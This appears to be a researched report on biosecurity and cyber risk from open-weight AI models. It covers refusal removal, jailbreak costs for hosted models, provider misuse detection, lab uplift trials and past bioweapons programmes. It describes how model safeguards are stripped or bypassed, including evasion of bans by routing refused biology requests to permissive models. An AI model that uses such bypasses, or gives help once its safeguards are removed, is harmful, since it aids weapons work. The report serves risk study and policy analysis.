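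An attacker may not need to alter an open model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Two kinds of misleading input worked on the original model 64% and 92% of the time, and an altered copy worked 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a rival's product with its own, but other testers have had similar results with Chinese open-weight models.

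Open models may have few refusals to remove for technical cyber and biology tasks. AISI described its July cyber tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, but usually complied after a few more tries. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

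Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. These discussions are evidence of interest, but not of successful use.

Only one person has to pay to remove a model's refusals, because anyone can share the altered weights. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. If he is right, later users avoid the $4,400 and pay only for the download and a machine to run the model on.

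### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals exposes only what a model can already do. A well-funded attacker could also train the model to be better at dangerous work. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested both approaches on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. The model fits on a high-end laptop, so their results are directly relevant to AI run on home computers.

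OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using the company's most effective training methods. Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to 0% while its scores on general tests such as GPQA held steady.

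The researchers compared this model with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's hosted o3 that did not refuse. That version of o3 represented the most someone could get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it, so the comparison is close to a direct test of the premise that hosted models can be misused anyway.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. On a test of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the approximate human expert score of 20%. The altered model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other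 three biology tests. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's model with web browsing by about three to five points.

The cyber results were weaker. The released model had never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts is probably practical only for a well-funded attacker working on a private copy of the software.

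Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. This is good evidence for the low-risk argument as of August 2025, because even an attacker with a million dollars would have done about as well, or better, with a jailbroken o3. The team also did not further train the rival open-weight models, so the study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But the team used fairly little training data and basic supporting tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model.

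The study's cyber findings are out of date. Within a year, open-weight models that need a server were completing simulated intrusions and building working exploits. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the level OpenAI calls "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a changing standard, using internal frameworks and without external oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI alone decided whether the results were good enough. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's study can't show that those releases were safe, even if its conclusion about gpt-oss was correct.

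### Safeguards meant to survive a download

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy, and refusal removal undoes it, so researchers have looked for more durable protection to build into the weights.

Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that removing refusals exposes little the model could misuse. Leaving knowledge out is much easier than removing it later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and the protection held up fairly well against later tampering. Filtering seems to work best when it excludes a whole scientific field.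 It works less well for narrow topics and does not reliably prevent general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

Filtering can also remove useful material. O'Brien and others' filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. A developer may discover only after a long training run that a filter missed something, and then have to start again. In cybersecurity, harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge, because defenders have to understand how attacks work.

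OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had little visible effect. Halving the data is much milder than removing a whole field, so this result does not contradict the more successful experiments. But users learn very little from a developer's statement that it filtered the data unless the developer also tests what the model still knows.

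Web access also limits how well filtering training data protects, because a model that never learned a published fact may still be able to look it up. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology model came from removing refusals and from browsing. Filtering probably protects best when the model runs offline or the information is hard to find.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer tries to train the model so that later attempts to make it harmful fail, or take much more time and data. Casper and colleagues expect that someone with enough data and computing power can undo any such safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it burdensome. If a developer raised the cost of altering GLM-5.3 tenfold, to $44,000, most hobbyists would give up. A criminal group might not, and it could then share the altered weights with the hobbyists. The extra cost would delay the first altered copy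 but would not necessarily reduce how many people eventually used one.

Özcan and colleagues note that critics find these methods either too easy to get around or too damaging to a model's useful abilities, but they think it is too early to give up on them and want developers to invest more in making them work. A delay of a few months could still be useful, for the same reason that the lag behind the frontier is useful.

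### How hard hosted models are to jailbreak

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four hosted models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and estimated what it would cost an attacker to break each one. Its researchers split known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined the parts automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking.

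Researchers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks across xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $58 for every area, or $24 for cyber alone, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. They found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

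These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, so a beginner without it would have to do more work. A skilled attacker could do better, since expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also deliberately withheld some attacks. The results therefore show that the two stronger models resisted a large set of known techniques, but not that they are secure.

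*State of Jailbreaks*, by Xander Davies of AISI, reports that every frontier model tested could be jailbroken, although the time needed for some rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and he attributes the improvement to engineering effort. His findings on the best-defended models are less reassuring than FAR.AI's, possibly because an expert who spends hours on one model can invent attacks that an automatic search through known techniques would miss.

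These results weaken the claim that anyone can jailbreak the best hosted model. A person with $58 and the right tools can break a poorly defended model, but for the models FAR.AI could not break, the estimated cost is more than three times what Anthropic spent altering GLM-5.3. For most attackers, the realistic alternative to an altered open model is therefore the best hosted model they can jailbreak, which may be well behind the best one on sale. FAR.AI measured how hard the models were to break, not how much dangerous work a jailbroken one could do, so its results don't show whether a jailbroken Grok would be more useful to an attacker than GLM-5.3.

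The price of jailbreaking hosted models can also change quickly. FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, so xAI and Google could make their models much harder to break without any new research.

### What a provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In all five cases they had got around its ban on use from certain countries, and Anthropic closed their accounts when it found them.

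One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

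Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic judged that these models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. The hosted safeguards succeeded here, but if an open-weight model had been better at biology than Haiku 4.5, the researcher could have switched to it and got more help without Anthropic knowing.

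In the other cases the classifiers did not stop the work. Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project involved weakening a virus. Two other researchers worked on toxins largely unimpeded, because Anthropic designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic found these cases by examining accounts and patterns of use, which only a provider that keeps records can do.

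Hosted use does not always leave a useful record. The chikungunya platform hid its users' requests behind a service that did not retain data, and some users kept reaching Claude that way after the bans. In one of the criminal cases in the same report, attackers used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, and the traffic the provider could see appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

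### Comparing the two routes

The table sets out the figures for both routes. Where they differ between models, it gives the range.

| | Removing refusals from an open-weight model | Jailbreaking a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | About $4,400 in computing for GLM-5.3; nothing if someone else has shared an altered copy | $58 to under $300 for two models; over $14,000 for two others |
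| Repeat cost | Only the cost of running the model | Usage fees, plus a new jailbreak or account after each fix or ban |
| Loss of ability | None on science tests; a few percent on some cyber tests | No figures from FAR.AI's test |
| Can the provider fix it? | Not in copies already downloaded | Yes |
| Does anyone see the use? | Nobody, on the user's own machine; a hosting company might, on a rented server | The provider, unless the service keeps no records |
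| Ability of the model reached | Several months behind the frontier, and usually further behind on a laptop | Up to the frontier, if the attacker can break the best model |

Open-weight models are often cheaper to run as well. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices for using the models on their servers, so they don't apply directly to home computers.

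The skeptics' strongest point is that someone who could jailbreak a stronger hosted model would probably have little use for an older one. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, while GLM-5.3 completed 130. The reply is that access to the jailbroken model might not last, which matters more for a long project than for a quick question.

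To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project has a 60% chance of success with a jailbroken hosted model if nobody interrupts it, and a 25% chance with an older local model. If the provider has a 20% chance each week of ending the attacker's access for good, an n-week project using the hosted model succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ.

The hosted route has a 48% chance of success on a one-week project, nearly twice the local model's. The two are about equal at four weeks, and by eight weeks the hosted route's chance falls to 10%. But the operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of a ban, so for someone that persistent the weekly risk of losing access for good may be closer to 5%. At that rate, the hosted route still has a 40% chance after eight weeks, and the local model has the better chance only after about 17 weeks.

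The calculation leaves out deterrence. Anthropic shares some of its findings with the authorities, so a criminal who uses a hosted model risks being arrested as well as losing the account. This probably matters most to people who might otherwise try something once. Professional criminals may have false identities and stolen accounts, and government agencies may not care about either risk.

People can also combine the two routes, which the argument treats as alternatives. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design and build a platform for monitoring the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models on its own premises, so when Anthropic banned the consultant's account, the design help ended but the platform was not affected. The chikungunya platform likewise kept using Claude for most work and switched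 to other models for what Claude would refuse. An open-weight model can help users like these without beating the best hosted model, either by doing the work the hosted model refuses or by continuing to run after the account is gone.

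## Trials of whether AI helps people with biological work

The tests of altered open models measured what the models could write, but the premise that materials and tacit knowledge are the bottleneck for serious weapons depends on what people can do with that writing. To study this, researchers have given some volunteers an AI model and internet access, and others only internet access. The volunteers with AI have usually scored higher on written tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. In the only large trial in a working laboratory, they were no more likely to complete the laboratory work.

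### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet, with chatbots and the AI answers in search engines blocked.

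From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

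The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, so they were closer to an open-weight model with its refusals removed than to what ordinary customers get.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table combines that result with the rates for single tasks in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

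| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five people without it. The AI group did better on four of the five single tasks, but chance could explain each of these differences. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference by the usual test. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of many the researchers made, so it deserves less weight than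 the main result.

AI did seem to help people get further. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often.

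Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's opinion of its models fell, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

An earlier pilot had a similar result but is too small to add much evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a routine genetic-engineering exercise with bacteria to about ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The two groups' results did not differ significantly.

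### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks in Hong's trial, so one or two could change the comparison between the groups. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for higher success rates, around 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.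 By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would require around 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but four did. The virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

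Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For finishing all three core tasks, they estimated a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

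Mid-2025 AI probably gave novices a modest advantage that was too small for a trial of this size to confirm. Even at 2.35 times the internet-only rate, about 85% of novices would still have failed to finish. But if many people tried, and each success could be a catastrophe, 1.3 times as many successes could matter a great deal.

The people who finished also don't look like average novices. If success at assembling DNA and success at producing the virus were independent, we would expect about two people in each group to complete both. Four people in one group and five in the other did, which suggests that a few able or persistent people did well at everything, although the numbers are tiny. Someone trying to build a weapon would have chosen to do so and might be more like them than like the average participant.

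The trial therefore gives mixed support to the premise about skill. More than nine in ten novices failed despite having a well-stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise, and access to the AI did not change that. But five people with almost no training finished using only the internet. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn the necessary skills from a mentor.

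A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Active Site says that producing the harmless virus is also generally simpler than making influenza. But participants could use their models only during sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, while someone working alone could take a year. The trial also skipped the stages where written advice might help most, such as making a plan and finding suppliers.

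### Planning exercises

Earlier studies tested those stages on paper, with weaker models. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, small teams of experts played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were and concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

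OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. They all answered written questions on five stages of making a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

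With 25 people in each group, OpenAI could have detected only very large effects. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and the students did not, so the experts' larger gain may come from the model instead of their training. OpenAI noticed that participants found published information more easily than it expected, which supports the view that written information was not scarce to begin with.

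Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive. RAND had recruited just 15 groups, and he thought both studies were more useful as guides to designing better research. His criticism is fair, and it applies to anyone who still cites them as evidence that AI gives no help. Both studies tested models that are now far behind the ones people can download.

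Anthropic's trials found larger effects. In 2025 it had volunteers plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without its models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains were notable and contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level. Company trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on written work, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

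These studies found no measurable gain in early 2024 and a clear one in 2026. Their designs and graders differed too much to treat the results as a growth curve, but the change is what one would expect if newer models' written advice is better.

### Questions that defeat virologists

In early 2025, AI models overtook specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the best model, o3, got 43.8% right and did better than 94% of the virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The test is closer to practical know-how than a textbook exam is, so this result seriously challenged the idea that AI lacks the relevant knowledge.

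A model may score well on a test without a novice being able to get the same knowledge out of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight sets of biology problems, using models from the same period as Hong's trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, each did coding or design problems under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

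Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

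The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. People sometimes overruled a correct answer or did not know how to get the best one. Nearly 90% of the AI group gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This supports the premise that people could misuse hosted models anyway, at least in 2025. Providers have since made the safeguards on some models much harder to bypass.

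AI brought no gain on one long virology design task, where the AI group scored 53% and the group without AI scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key paper for that task, and they suspect this meant people had to interpret a paper rather than find one. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the scores, so the lack of a gain is hard to interpret. Across the whole study, their analysis suggests that AI may have helped more by correcting major errors than by finding information.

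### Why gains on paper did not reach the bench

Of the two studies with mid-2025 models, one found a large gain and the other found no significant gain. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the sizes of such effects, because the studies measure different things. A written question requires only a correct answer, whereas in a laboratory someone also has to carry out the instructions, and a mistake at any point can ruin a week's work.

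Novices are also bad at knowing what to ask. Experts write the questions in tests like the virology one, and include the relevant details in technical language. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details matter, and may not notice when the reply is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their participants benefited less from the models than one would expect from the test scores. Another possible reason, given the popularity of YouTube, is that people learn some techniques better by watching them than by reading about them.

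Some of the contrast is also statistical. Zhang's participants answered many questions, each of which added information. Hong's main measure was a single yes or no per person after eight weeks, and it was nearly always no. AI could therefore have helped participants in both studies but shown a clear effect only in Zhang's.

In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that biosecurity assessments overestimate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, because much of it can be put into words. They questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But they assessed the guidance themselves and had no novice try to follow it. Hong's trial, which came out two months later, came closer to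 testing whether novices could use such guidance. It used newer models, and most participants failed. The trial doesn't settle how strong the barrier is, because its participants were beginners.

Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university biology to benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with such people. There are only demonstrations without a comparison group, such as one in which junior researchers edited genes with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. AI can also replace some manual skill by programming a robot. In three laboratory experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a robot assembled DNA correctly by following programs that OpenAI's o4-mini had written. A robot is expensive and someone has to set it up, so this is less relevant to a person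 at home than to a well-funded group.

### Mid-2025 models on home computers

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), counted four frontier model launches during the trial's eight weeks. Developers in 2026 treat their newer models as having reached the first chemical and biological threshold in their safety policies, the level at which they expect a model to give meaningful help with known weapons. This does not mean anyone has shown novices succeeding in a laboratory. Companies used to rule out danger by pointing out that models did worse than experts on biology tests, but METR notes that this argument no longer works.

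For home computers, though, a trial of mid-2025 models is about the right age. Laptop-class models trail the frontier by roughly 6 to 12 months on general tests, so by late 2026 a good desktop or high-end laptop should run models comparable to those Hong's participants used. OpenAI's retrained copy of gpt-oss-120b had already roughly matched o3 on some biology tests. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that today's local models would not help most novices finish this kind of work.

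Local models would probably help a little less than the hosted models in the trial. Small models know fewer facts, and gpt-oss-120b cannot read images, which 60% of the trial's AI group used. An ordinary 16 GB laptop can run only a much weaker model. Participants could also switch between three companies' models and compare their answers. Since the trial, though, better software for searching papers and checking sequences has appeared, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI.

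The evidence will soon be out of date for home machines too. If the lag holds, by about mid-2027 laptops will be able to run models equivalent to those that developers now place at their first threshold. No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters in Parry's survey expected 7% of the group using AI to finish a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time, so these low figures may be an overcorrection.

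The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. METR's author proposes running one about every six months on several models at once. He thinks this would work where developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but he says the reasoning fails for releases that nobody can roll back. An open-weight developer would need the result before publishing. Because downloadable models lag behind hosted frontier models, a trial of a hosted one could show what a downloadable one will be able to do the following year. But Hong's results arrived ten months after o3's release, when small models had nearly caught up with it, so the next trial would have to be quicker to give that warning.

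## What past weapons programmes show about skill and materials

The laboratory trials tested beginners for a few weeks on harmless tasks, so skeptics turn to history for evidence about people who were trying to make weapons. Several governments and one wealthy cult spent years on biological weapons and mostly achieved much less than they had hoped.

### Where the tacit-knowledge argument comes from

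The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that scientists depend on know-how they pick up through practice, as *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) recounts. The scholars Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel applied this idea to weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programmes. She explains what she thinks other analysts got wrong in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

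Interviews with veterans of past biological weapons programmes pointed to knowledge as the main obstacle. American veterans said they had needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons, even though the programme had recruited from Harvard and MIT. The Soviet Union staffed a new institute in the 1970s with leading virologists, and they needed about five years, with weapons specialists from another site to train them. People who thought biological weapons must be easy to make had reasoned from nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, so controlling the material goes a long way towards controlling the weapon. Biological equipment, by contrast, has many peaceful uses and is on open sale.

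Vogel found a similar problem in ordinary science. A researcher from Belgium spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a technique for preparing cells. By the end he could do it there, but not after he went home. The scientists could only guess at the reason, which may have been the water.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up, because no member has all of it. Organisations also have working habits that affect whether experiments succeed. She argues that written instructions leave all of this out, whether they come from a journal or an AI model.

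When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make such a weapon, they first said it would be easy. They changed their minds only after she took them through the process stage by stage. Experts may forget how much they know, or her questions may have led them towards her own view. Such forgetting may also explain why the virologists in Parry's survey overestimated the novices.

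### A Soviet weapon moves to Kazakhstan

A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and passed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, with extensive protocols and samples. The factory took five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and skills took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Similarly, a new site could not produce a smallpox weapon until the weapon's designers came to help.

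The experience at Stepnogorsk is good evidence about the limits of written advice. The staff there had better instructions than any language model is likely to give, along with a factory, salaries and the backing of a superpower. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a production site in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

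The way the Soviet biological weapons programme was organised made its problems worse. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, recount her finding that rigid planning, shortages and political interference led staff to concentrate on following the correct procedure, and sometimes to fake results. Secrecy also made it harder for staff to learn from each other. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but continued its programme covertly, and a covert programme has to limit contact between its staff so that few of them know the whole. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that this constraint affects secret programmes of every size.

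The Soviet programme was long delayed, but it did eventually produce anthrax by the hundreds of tons. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, objects that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands had the wind blown towards the city, yet the book dates large-scale testing of the anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. An army wants a weapon that is predictable and spares its own troops, but a terrorist may not care about either. The Soviet delays may therefore exaggerate how long it takes to make a weapon that could kill many people. However, the leak came from a large state plant, which a small group could not have built.

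### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, which interviewed cult members, some of them on death row. The think tank CNAS (2011) published the results. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and sprayed what it had made in and around Tokyo. The material seems to have harmed no one, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

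The head of the programme had trained in virology, but both agents come from bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". The cult struggled with contamination, and its spraying equipment worked badly.

Secrecy did at least as much damage. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared the police could trace an order, and Bleek thinks it most likely never obtained a harmful strain. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. The cult also lost practical knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji, according to Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers. The senior members running the projects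 exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara.

Bleek concludes that the cult failed for several reasons, and that if it had solved one problem, the others would probably have stopped it.

The same cult did make the nerve agent sarin. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The chemical programme had the same leader, money and need to hide, so bad organisation can't fully explain the biological failure. Danzig thought trained people could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. The cult could also buy the equipment and materials it needed for sarin on the open market.

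Bleek also thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, and that a later group might be more competent. This weakens the skeptics' use of the case, because a knowledgeable adviser might have spotted some of the cult's mistakes, and a language model can give advice. But a model could not have supplied the organism or the experience of growing it.

### How much a few failures can prove

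Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers five programmes, run by the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She treats the last three, which were smaller and secret, as failures. Three failures are too few to show, by count alone, that such programmes usually fail. Even if they succeeded 63% of the time, three failures in a row would happen about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

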